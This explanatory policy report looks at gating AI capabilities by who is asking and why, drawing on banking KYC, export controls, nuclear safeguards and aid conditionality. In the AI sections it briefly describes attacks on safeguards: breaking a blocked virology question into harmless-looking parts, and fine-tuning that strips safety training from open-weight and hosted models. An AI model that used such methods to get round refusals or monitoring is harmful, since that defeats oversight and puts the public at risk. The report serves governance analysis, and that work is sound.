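# Conditioning access to AI systems on recipient identity and intended use

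## What does it mean to condition access to AI on who is asking and why?

Conditional access to AI means that whoever controls a capability (the provider) grants access only to recipients who meet stated conditions, and can withdraw it if they stop meeting them. Providers are mostly AI companies, cloud companies and governments, and a recipient can be a person, an organisation or a state. Conditional access matters most for dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

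Finding flaws in software is the usual example. Suppose a hospital's security team gives an AI model the code of its patient-records program and asks it to find an exploitable flaw so that the team can fix it. A thief with a copy of the program types an identical request because he wants to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives nearly the same example, in which a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may lead to a patch or to a break-in.

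AI providers already use safeguards to keep their models from helping with harm. They train models to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, which are programs that label each request or answer as harmless or suspect. These safeguards work on text, but *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that text is not enough to settle ambiguous cases, and that a liar can easily make up any context a user might add, such as a claim to work for a hospital. A strict safeguard therefore refuses some legitimate users (false refusals), while a lenient one helps some malicious users (false approvals). Attackers can also exploit a lenient safeguard by taking a question it would block, such as how to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system, and breaking it into mundane questions about viral proteins that each pass.

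Screening recipients uses facts from outside the conversation. It is usually modeled on know your customer (KYC), a practice in which banks check who a customer is, who owns it and what activity to expect from it, then watch for activity that doesn't match.

### Four questions that screening mixes up

"Who is asking and why" bundles together four questions, and evidence that settles one of them can be worthless for another.

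A passport, a company registration or a researcher's institutional account establishes who a user is. Wybitul puts the cost of a commercial identity check at under $2 per user. These checks confirm a person's identity but don't show whether that person intends to misuse the system. They do leave a trail for investigators to follow after misuse occurs, and may deter some of it.

A provider may want to know who controls a customer, because a company that looks acceptable on paper may belong to someone the provider would refuse. Ownership registers, lists of directors and sanctions lists can help show this. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrow a US definition under which a beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. Their warning signs include a board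 with significant ties to a "country of concern" and internet addresses located there. Both are proxy criteria, traits that stand in for what the provider wants to know. The end user, the party that finally uses the service, may be neither the customer nor its owner, so Egan and Heim would have providers look into anyone to whom a customer sublets.

A recipient can offer only weak evidence of what it will do with an AI system. It can describe its intended use, sign an attestation (a statement with consequences if it is false), or produce a licence or track record that makes the description plausible. A biosafety certificate, for example, shows only that some authority has trusted its holder with dangerous material in the past. Egan and Heim concede that cloud companies will struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose, partly because some sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically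 impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

Providers can use logs, classifiers and billing records to see what a user is doing now, the only question in the set that they can answer by direct observation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, monitoring helps developers cut off malicious users, but some forms of misuse are hard to detect and enforcement can get in the way of useful safety research. Providers also cannot observe what happens outside their own systems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that enforce rules on their own use, acknowledges that misuse depends on what someone does with the result of a computation, which the chip cannot detect. Its example is a search for vulnerabilities. If a model reports a flaw in a hospital's software, the provider cannot see whether the user then repairs the flaw or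 exploits it elsewhere.

### What a provider can withhold

A provider can withhold four things: the specialised chips that AI runs on, time on those chips through a cloud service, a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training and needs to run), and the use of a hosted model, which stays on the provider's machines and responds over the internet. These differ mainly in what the provider can still do after granting access.

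| What the recipient gets | What the provider can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Chips | Very little, though the buyer cannot copy them |
| Cloud computing | See how much each customer uses; cut the customer off at any time |
| Model weights | Nothing to that copy, which the recipient can alter, duplicate and pass on |
| Use of a hosted model | Monitor, limit, change the rules, update safeguards, revoke |

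Egan and Heim contrast the top two rows. Once a chip has been exported, nobody can take it back or control how it is used, and a buyer can pool chips that were harmless individually. A cloud customer, by contrast, has computing power only while the provider supplies it.

Access to a model's weights is the hardest kind to control because copying them costs almost nothing. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download and run. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) explain that the developer can then no longer monitor downloaded copies, limit their rate of use, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or retire the model. Users can also remove the safeguards built into the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200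 of computing. A developer who later finds a problem can publish a fix, but the fix works only where downstream developers choose to install it (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting weights addresses the wrong problem. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, also removed the guardrails from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Toh and Jain accept this finding but answer that a host can detect such an attack and revoke the customer's access, while nobody can do either for a downloaded copy. They seem right about that difference, but their answer doesn't address the benefits of open weights, which include private local use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies. Toh and Jain would themselves keep weights open for less capable systems.

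Hosting also lets a provider give different recipients different capabilities. The simplest way is to use a classifier that checks the user's credentials whenever an answer is in a sensitive category. Serving separately trained models would be more robust, since the public model would not contain the restricted knowledge, but Wybitul judged it impractical to maintain dozens of variants. He instead outlined a single model with detachable expert modules, an idea he called entirely theoretical. A year later, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reported a working method of this general kind, GRAM, on models of up to 5 billion parameters. In one test, an 800-million-parameter model learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as separable capabilities. Once GRAM had removed a capability, it was harder to restore through malicious fine-tuning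 than after "unlearning", the usual method of suppressing knowledge after training.

### From structured access to differential access

In AI, the idea grew out of a debate over whether researchers should release models that someone might misuse. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, thought this was the wrong question. A model is information, which people can copy, but it is also a tool, which people can be allowed to use for some purposes without holding a copy. Sharing only some of the information works badly for dual-use technology, because no amount of information enables only the good uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could either do nothing with the model or find a substitute for the missing code online and use it without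 restriction.

In Shevlane's account, structured access means letting people use an AI system without giving them the information underlying it. This requires use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from rebuilding the system without the use controls. Some use controls are built into the software, while others are procedural. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose patients can turn away applicants who plan to use it for diagnosis, rather than remove medical text from its training data. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI treated extracting keywords as generally safe, banned spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case.

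Egan and Heim proposed checking who buys large amounts of computing power, rather than who uses a model. The US government would require cloud companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on any customer whose purchases approached the amount of computing used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. This would have applied to a handful of customers. The company would verify the customer and its beneficial owners, ask for a general description of the purpose, watch for usage that did not fit it, and report high-risk cases to the government. Usage might trigger warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) later included KYC for buyers of computing power, along with chip tracking and export controls,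 in a larger plan for halting dangerous training runs altogether.

Both proposals date from a period when attention centered on large training runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the computing thresholds regulators adopted still apply to training and leave out inference, the running of a finished model. Checking the users of a hosted model is different because a training customer is large, easy to identify and committed to a long contract, while a hosted model receives a great many small requests, many of them from other programs. The four commercial services that Ansari examined all tie requests to an authenticated account and can trace them, but he notes that this falls short of full KYC.

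Differential access, a strategy for cybersecurity that dates from 2025, starts from the opposite worry to Shevlane's. If providers think only about misuse, defenders go without tools that attackers will eventually steal, build or download. The provider should therefore shape access so that defenders come out ahead, and it has three approaches to choose from:

- *Promote access*, for modest capabilities: open release, early access or discounts, with few checks.
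- *Manage access*, for the middle of the range: tiers of recipients. A major operating-system developer might get the model with minimal safeguards. A vetted independent researcher could use it to build a demonstration exploit but not to plan an attack on a named target, and everyone else would get the ordinary safeguarded version.
- *Deny by default*, for capabilities that would put a small criminal group on a level with a state: a few selected defenders, under continuous monitoring. The provider might also keep the model to itself and run attack tests for others as a service.

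The choice depends on how capable the model is, on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's strongest area determines its level. The choice also depends on how securely the defender can handle the tool and how much the rest of society relies on that defender.

In the hospital example, the security team would apply by stating the intended use and naming the staff who would have access. The provider, or a third party if the applicant competes with the provider, would then decide whether to authorise access after checking the hospital's legal status, its internal security and perhaps the backgrounds of those staff. Approval could require regular revalidation, or lapse once the team had patched the relevant program. Each session would need a login backed by a physical security key, because otherwise anyone who stole the team's password would gain its permissions.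 For the riskiest models, the team might have to work at a secured terminal in a controlled building. The hospital could well fail these checks, though. Hospitals, schools and water utilities are frequent targets with weak security, and a strict version of the strategy would benefit them only through their software suppliers.

Companies now run such programmes under the name "trusted access". OpenAI, for example, reduces refusals on some models for eligible cyber defenders. The best evidence so far on the effects of selective access comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access, from spring 2026, to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms mainly with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The chosen firms more than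 doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities relative to the excluded firms, and fixed reported flaws as fast as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. Much of that fall must come from the increase in disclosures, since the number of exploited flaws did not change, but the extra disclosures did not lead to more attacks. The exact sizes of these effects should be treated with some caution because Anthropic picked the firms and Chinese firms disclose under different rules.

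### The case for screening and the case against it

The case for screening recipients rests on how poor the alternatives are. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* notes that a developer who cannot tell recipients apart must serve either everyone or no one. Wybitul adds that where a provider would refuse a request anyway, offering verification can only help legitimate users, who can still accept the refusal if they prefer. Verification is harder to justify for requests that a model now answers freely, because honest users lose something. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, not far above the roughly 0.5% that one existing set of classifiers refuses by mistake. That figure is an average over all users, and a working virologist would face the requirement constantly, but virologists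 are also best placed to pass the check and would need to do so only once. Glasswing suggests that the gains for defenders can be large.

One objection to conditioning access is that it gives whoever does the screening power over whoever asks. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a closed model leaves defence dependent on a vendor's private allocation decisions. Mosk's results show the effect of such decisions. Software from the chosen firms became safer relative to software from firms in excluded countries, and independent researchers, who also had no access, shifted their searches to other companies' code. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone the tool leaves each user free to use it but with no say over what others do with it. Even if those bodies set the rules, someone would still control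 who gets access. Screening also reduces privacy because it ties a real name to each request, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries is more intrusive than monitoring training runs. Determined adversaries will try to evade screening. Egan and Heim expected them to split big projects into pieces below the threshold and hide behind shell companies, and Ansari finds today's mechanisms ready only for users of low to medium capability. Even perfect screening would help only for a limited time, since OpenAI regards the worldwide spread of cyber-capable AI as almost certain and describes the present lead as temporary.

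## How did banks, exporters and nuclear suppliers come to screen their customers?

### Banking

Know-your-customer checks developed in banking as a way to find criminal money. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records that investigators could use and to report cash transactions above $10,000, but banks could still decide how much to find out about a customer. In 1989 the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes international standards against money laundering. Its recommendations are not law, but its members inspect one another's systems and publish the names of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries as riskier. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Patriot Act required US banks to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. Casinos, insurers, dealers in precious stones and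 credit card operators must now also run anti-money-laundering programmes, as Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) sets out.

When a small furniture importer asks a US bank for an account, the bank starts with *customer identification*. It collects a name, an address and an identifying number, and verifies them against documents or databases.

The bank then carries out *customer due diligence*. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) dates the rule requiring this to 2016, and the rule took effect in 2018. The bank must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one person who runs it. It must also understand the relationship well enough to build a risk profile, which might show that the company sells furniture and expects about $30,000 a month in payments. This profile is the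 closest that banking comes to recording an intended use, and the customer supplies most of it.

Bank screening is weak at establishing who owns a company. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, distinguishes verifying a named owner's identity from verifying that this person owns the company. Banks may take the customer's word on ownership unless they have reason to doubt it, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*. A launderer can therefore get through by paying a cousin with a clean record to sign as owner. Congress had created a federal ownership register that might have given banks a second source, but FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting to it in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

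Banks apply *enhanced due diligence* to riskier customers. The Patriot Act requires it for large private accounts held by foreigners and for some accounts held by foreign banks. FATF extends it to foreign politicians and senior officials, whose jobs give them chances to take bribes. The bank asks where the money came from, gets a senior manager's approval and watches the account more closely.

Once the account is open, the bank compares its activity with the profile. If the furniture importer starts receiving $400,000 a month from abroad and forwards it the same day, an employee looks into it. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a *suspicious-activity report* with FinCEN, normally within 30 days. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime, and it is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. It can still ask what a payment is for or where the funds came from,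 as regulators confirmed in September 2026. US institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023.

By the available estimates, these controls stop very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized less than 1% of illicit flows, probably nearer 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, found that EU states ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol calculated that authorities worldwide recover about $3 billion of some $3 trillion in criminal proceeds each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for each dollar recovered.

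Nobody can count laundered money directly, so these percentages depend on guessed totals. Pol's cost figure may also be too high. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, looked at 11 US banks in 2020 and found direct costs of about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and under 1% at the three largest. Recoveries also leave out any crime that screening deters or helps to solve. FinCEN, for instance, used 33,904 reports to trace about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to digital-asset scams. Even so, the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the system to be intercepting a large share of laundered money. The system is better at producing records that help trace payments than at stopping them. FinCEN itself accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to the National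 Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

Governments have also found new purposes for customer screening. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would expressly allow banks to ask about an owner's immigration status and right to work. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) points out that the rule would not require banks to ask in every case, but WilmerHale warns that a later administration may want to know why a bank asked.

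### Export control, from CoCom to the Entity List

Screening by exporters grew out of an embargo. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, an informal body that met in Paris. Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and later China, and any member could veto an exception. The controls depended mainly on where goods were going, and exporters could evade them by lying about what the goods were. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, after telling the Japanese licensing authorities that the machines were a much simpler model.

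CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has operated since 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia. The members agree on separate lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and they tell one another about some of their sales and refusals. The arrangement has no target country, and no member can veto another's sale. With the Soviet bloc gone, governments had to ask more about each buyer and how it would use the goods.

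In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls dual-use exports, while the State Department controls weapons. An exporter first looks up the item on BIS's control list, which describes products by technical specification and gives the reasons for controlling each. The exporter then checks those reasons against the destination country to see whether it needs a licence. Most ordinary goods don't need a licence for most countries. In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

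A second set of rules can require a licence even for goods that are not on the list. These rules apply when the exporter knows that the item will help to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, or will go to certain military users. Legally, "knowledge" includes being aware that such a use or user is highly probable, and a seller can't avoid the rules by choosing not to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore publishes "Know Your Customer" guidance with a list of *red flags*. Examples include a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers, a buyer who turns down routine installation and training, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A seller who sees a red flag has to resolve it before shipping, but one who sees none may generally rely on what the customer says. Some rules also require an attestation from the buyer. BIS's *Framework for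 Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), now defunct, would have required some buyers of AI chips to sign a promise not to pass them on without permission.

The *Entity List* names particular foreign parties. To list one, BIS needs "specific and articulable facts" that give it reasonable cause to believe that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, War and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed party, and how often they get one depends on the administration. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, mostly for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones under the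 Trump administration in the last three quarters of 2025.

For years a listed company could keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by half or more. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that BIS adds their stakes together, so one listed owner with 30% and another with 20% are enough. A company whose board answers to a listed party with a 40% stake would stay outside the rule, because the rule counts only ownership, not control. Exporters could no longer rely on searching for a name and would have to research who owns each buyer.

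The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule after six weeks, and the bureau has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. The US agreed to this as part of a trade truce in which China suspended limits on its rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The truce therefore changed the depth of screening for reasons other than the risk that buyers pose.

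BIS can also send a single exporter an *"is informed" letter*, telling it that a particular product, buyer or destination now needs a licence because of the risk of a prohibited use. The letter binds the exporter at once, without public notice or comment, and competitors may not hear of it unless the exporter discloses it. In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed a letter restricting sales of its leading AI chips to China and Russia, some weeks before BIS published general rules. These letters let officials act quickly on information they can't publish, but leave outsiders with almost no way to judge whether the government treats similar companies alike.

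Controlled technology can be "exported" without leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who is an Iranian citizen, US law treats this as an export to Iran, called a *deemed export*. The employer may need a licence before the colleague can see the design. The rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and exempts US permanent residents and people with asylum. It uses nationality as a proxy criterion for the chance that knowledge will reach a foreign government. Employers can check nationality easily, but it is a poor guide to any one person's intentions. The rule can delay a loyal foreign employee and still let a US citizen who plans to sell the design see it without a licence.

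The United States has also tried approving recipients in advance. BIS vets a foreign facility and designates it a *validated end user*, which can then receive specified items without a licence for each shipment, in return for keeping records and accepting visits. In 2025 BIS revoked this status for foreign-owned chip factories in China. In its annual report, BIS calls the arrangement a loophole that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants there receive chipmaking equipment without licences.

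### Checking use after delivery

After a licence or a red-flag review, the exporter usually loses sight of the goods. The US government then relies on visits. In the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a Commerce *end-use check* has five stages:

1. A specialist in the US searches shipping records, licences and intelligence for a risky shipment or buyer.
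2. Officials arrange a visit with the US embassy, the foreign government or the company.
3. An officer goes to the site, looks for the item and asks how the company uses it.
4. The specialist files the evidence and proposes a rating, which a supervisor approves.
5. If the rating is bad, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list, and may open an investigation or nominate the company for the public *Unverified List*.

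A *favourable* rating means the end user is complying, and an *unfavourable* rating means the officer found signs of misuse or diversion. The officer rates a check *unverified* when it can't be completed, for example because nobody at the address has heard of the company. Diaz Trade Law explains that a company can be put on the Unverified List without any finding of wrongdoing. Exporters then find it harder to ship to that company.

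The State Department has run a similar programme for commercial arms exports since 1990, called *Blue Lantern*. It checks some buyers before it approves a licence and others after shipment. Recent results from both programmes look like this:

| Programme | Year | Checks | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, cases related to Russia or Belarus | Fiscal 2022 | 174 | 2 unfavourable, 29 unverified |
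| Commerce, cases related to Russia or Belarus | Fiscal 2023 | 502 | 36 unfavourable, 65 unverified |
| Commerce, all countries | Fiscal 2025 | 1,840 | Annual report gives no breakdown |
| State, Blue Lantern | Fiscal 2024 | 341 closed | More than a third unfavourable |
| State, Blue Lantern | Fiscal 2025 | Over 350 closed | 27% unfavourable |

The Blue Lantern figures come from two summaries by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* and *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. They aren't directly comparable with Commerce's figures because Blue Lantern counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, while Commerce would rate many of the uncooperative companies as unverified. Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern result in 2025, with 55 cases. In another 29, the government had found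 derogatory information about the foreign party or judged it unreliable. About 20% of Commerce's Russia-related checks were either unfavourable or unverified, but only 6% gave positive signs of a violation.

Neither percentage is an estimate of how often exports are diverted, because officials choose cases that already look suspicious. Jensen notes that the State Department stresses that its checks are not random, and it concentrates on unfamiliar buyers, sensitive technology and odd shipping routes. Suppose officers check 500 of 100,000 sensitive shipments and find 100 diverted, for a published rate of 20%. If they are very good at picking out diverted shipments, those 100 could be nearly all of them, and the true rate would be about 0.1%. If they choose no better than chance, the true rate would be about 20%, or 20,000 shipments.

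It is hard to tell how well the specialists choose what to check. The inspector general interviewed all eight who had selected the Russia-related checks, and most either did not know of the bureau's guide to picking high-risk transactions or did not use it. They searched millions of records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One searched shipments from the past 12 months, another went back up to five years, and none carried out a risk assessment.

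BIS answered the criticism by citing the 20% of checks with bad results as evidence that the checks work. Those results show that officers find real problems, but not how many remain, and the audit concluded that BIS has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance. Some random checks would help. If BIS chose 300 of its yearly visits at random from licensed shipments, and the true diversion rate were 5%, it could estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, though most of those visits would be to honest companies.

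Even a random sample of visits would miss some diversion, because an officer sees the item on only one day, usually after officials have arranged the visit, and the owner can resell it the following week. A favourable rating is therefore better evidence of where the item was that day than of what the owner does with it.

The number of visits is also tiny. In the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covers China and Hong Kong, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports for checks after shipment in fiscal 2024, or roughly one in 10,000. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most US exports, such as farm goods, lie outside its authority or pose no security risk. That is fair, and the share of risky exports that officers visit must be higher. But nobody has published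 that share, and BIS declined the inspector general's recommendation to work out how many risky shipments it should check. During the period the Russia audit covered, BIS had 11 export control officers abroad and one analyst. Its worldwide total of checks has since grown from more than 1,440 in 2024, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, to 1,840 in fiscal 2025, of which only 54 took place before shipment.

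Some of the problems are administrative. Of 642 checks planned in China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open at the time of the audit, and officers had never carried out 23 of them, which managers learned from the auditors. In the Russia-related cases, BIS put none of the 29 parties with unverified checks on the Unverified List in 2022, and only 8 of 65 in 2023. One company had ignored requests for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be receiving goods. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it. The US government has similar trouble following up on weapons it transfers to other states. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents as possible violations, while the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019.

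### Nuclear supply, from pledges to inspections

Nuclear suppliers at first relied on their customers' promises. In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India pledged to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier secured inspections to check. The reactor started up in 1960, and India built its own plant nearby to separate plutonium from the used fuel. On May 18, 1974, India set off a nuclear device that contained plutonium from CIRUS.

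India denied that it had broken its word, calling the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The term was more plausible then than it is now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear explosions for excavation and other civil engineering. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would reconsider its cooperation if India used Canadian supplies for any nuclear explosive, but India had not accepted that reading of the agreement. Inspectors alone would not have settled the dispute, because the two governments disagreed about what the pledge prohibited. Canada suspended its nuclear assistance within days of the test.

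The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, already inspected some nuclear plants, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept *safeguards*, meaning IAEA accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material. India had not joined the treaty. After India's test, seven supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, asked buyers to promise not to use their purchases in any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, and to accept IAEA safeguards on them. Buyers also had to protect the material and get the supplier's consent before passing sensitive items on.

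Inspections of imported equipment could still miss a secret programme elsewhere in the buyer's country. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been pursuing nuclear weapons partly at undeclared sites while the IAEA inspected its declared ones. In 1992 the suppliers began to require safeguards on everything nuclear in the buyer's country, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. The suppliers could still waive their conditions for political reasons. In 2008 they exempted India from the requirement for countrywide safeguards, although India had tested more weapons by then.

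The heart of safeguards is *material accounting*, which resembles a stock check in a warehouse. The operator of a plant declares how much uranium or plutonium it started with, what came in or was produced, and what went out. It then measures what is left:

*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock.*

Inspectors weigh containers, take samples, measure radiation, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits. The IAEA mainly looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and the agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

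The sum rarely comes to zero, even when no material has been taken, because every measurement has some error. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year. A 1% uncertainty in its yearly balance is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting can't reliably detect the theft of one bomb's worth at such a plant, so inspectors rely on cameras, seals and more frequent balances. Their job is easier at an ordinary power reactor, where they can count the fuel assemblies.

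Inspectors can use accounting to check whether declared material is still where it should be without having to judge the owner's intentions. But accounting doesn't show what the owner plans to do later. A state can keep accurate records while it trains engineers and builds up stocks, then leave the treaty on three months' notice.

Software has no close equivalent to this balance. Plutonium takes large plants to make, gives off detectable radiation, and can only be in one place at a time. Copying a file leaves the original untouched, so an inspector who finds the original in place learns nothing about any copies. AI chips are a better match because an inspector can count them and read their serial numbers, but the inspector still can't tell from this whether a chip is being used to run a medical model or design a weapon. The logs of a hosted model don't solve this problem either, because no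 conservation law guarantees that harmful uses will show up as a shortfall.

### Identity, destination or use?

The regimes differ a good deal in what they can actually verify:

| Regime | Identity | Destination | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Verified at the start, though ownership often rests on the customer's word | Visible to the bank as far as the next account | Inferred from patterns of payment |
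| Dual-use exports | Screened against lists of names | Declared by the exporter, confirmed by a visit in a few cases | Seen briefly, if an officer visits |
| Nuclear supply | Seldom in doubt, since the state itself gives the undertakings | Verified by tracking declared material | Verified only as the absence of diversion |

Only nuclear suppliers come close to verifying how their product is used. They can do this because nuclear material can be counted and the recipient has agreed to repeated inspections. An AI company that checks a passport and asks for a statement of purpose has neither advantage, and does roughly what a bank does when a customer opens an account.

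## What did attaching conditions to foreign aid achieve?

Aid donors have often tried to change what recipients do, whereas banks and exporters screen customers mainly to avoid dealing with the wrong ones. Donors make support depend on what the recipient does or promises, a practice called conditionality. They have used it in so many countries, over so many years, that economists can measure some of the results.

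Donors have attached four main kinds of condition:

| Condition on | Main examples | How the donor checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | World Bank and IMF adjustment loans | Staff review laws, budgets and economic data before each instalment | The lender delays or cancels the next instalment |
| Past performance | Millennium Challenge Corporation scorecards | Officials compare published indicators from outside bodies | The country cannot get a new grant |
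| Conduct | The Leahy laws | Officials look for credible reports of abuses by a particular military or police unit | The unit gets no aid until its government acts |
| Speech or allegiance | The Mexico City Policy, the anti-prostitution pledge | The recipient signs an attestation | The donor can end the grant |

### Loans in exchange for reform

In 1980 the World Bank began making *structural adjustment loans*. Its ordinary loans paid for projects such as dams, but an adjustment loan went into a government's budget in return for promised reforms, such as cutting the deficit, lowering tariffs or selling state companies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments running short of foreign currency, sets similar conditions.

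Suppose a government promises the World Bank that it will end a fuel subsidy in return for a loan. The Bank pays part of the loan upfront and holds back the rest until its staff confirm that the subsidy has ended. Fuel prices are easy to check, but the government can bring the subsidy back once it has all the money. The Bank can then withhold only the next loan.

Dollar and Svensson, in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, studied 220 of these programmes, relying on the Bank's own evaluators to judge which had succeeded. Some measures of the Bank's effort, such as the staff time it spent on a loan, seemed at first to help. But staff may also spend more time on a programme because of how it is going. When Dollar and Svensson corrected for this, the effort measures no longer had any relationship with success. Domestic politics was related to success,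 with programmes failing more often under unelected or unstable governments and in countries with deep ethnic divisions.

The correction is the weakest part of the study. It relies on finding something that changes the Bank's effort without otherwise affecting the outcome, and nobody can be sure they have found it. The study also can't show what the same governments would have done with unconditional money, because every programme in the sample came with conditions. Economists at the IMF partly answered the worry about the correction in 2003, when they applied similar methods to the IMF's own programmes and also found that domestic politics mattered but the lender's effort did not.

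If these results are right, a lender does better by picking governments that already want to reform than by trying to buy reform from governments that don't. This favors screening recipients over bargaining with them, provided the lender can tell which governments want to reform.

### Favoured borrowers

Conditions also fail when the lender doesn't enforce them. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone, 2004) followed 53 African countries month by month from 1990 to 2000. The IMF suspends a programme when a country misses its targets, but suspensions can end within months, so many would not show up in annual figures. Stone found that suspensions were shorter for countries with influence over rich patrons, which he measured by US aid, votes at the United Nations and membership in institutions that link former colonies to former rulers. He concluded that donor governments intervened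 to prevent strict enforcement.

Stone found that favoured countries also had their programmes suspended more often, which is easy to explain if they expected forgiveness. Their shorter suspensions could also mean that they fixed their problems faster, perhaps with their patron's help, but it is hard to see why countries that were better at meeting the conditions would be suspended more often.

The economist Christopher Kilby found a similar pattern in World Bank adjustment lending to 97 countries between 1984 and 2005. He used inflation, deficits and other economic results as a rough measure of whether governments were keeping their promises. The Bank's payments depended less on those results in countries that voted with the United States at the UN. Critics can object that economic results are a poor measure of whether governments met a loan's actual terms, and that countries which vote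 with the United States may differ in ways Kilby could not measure.

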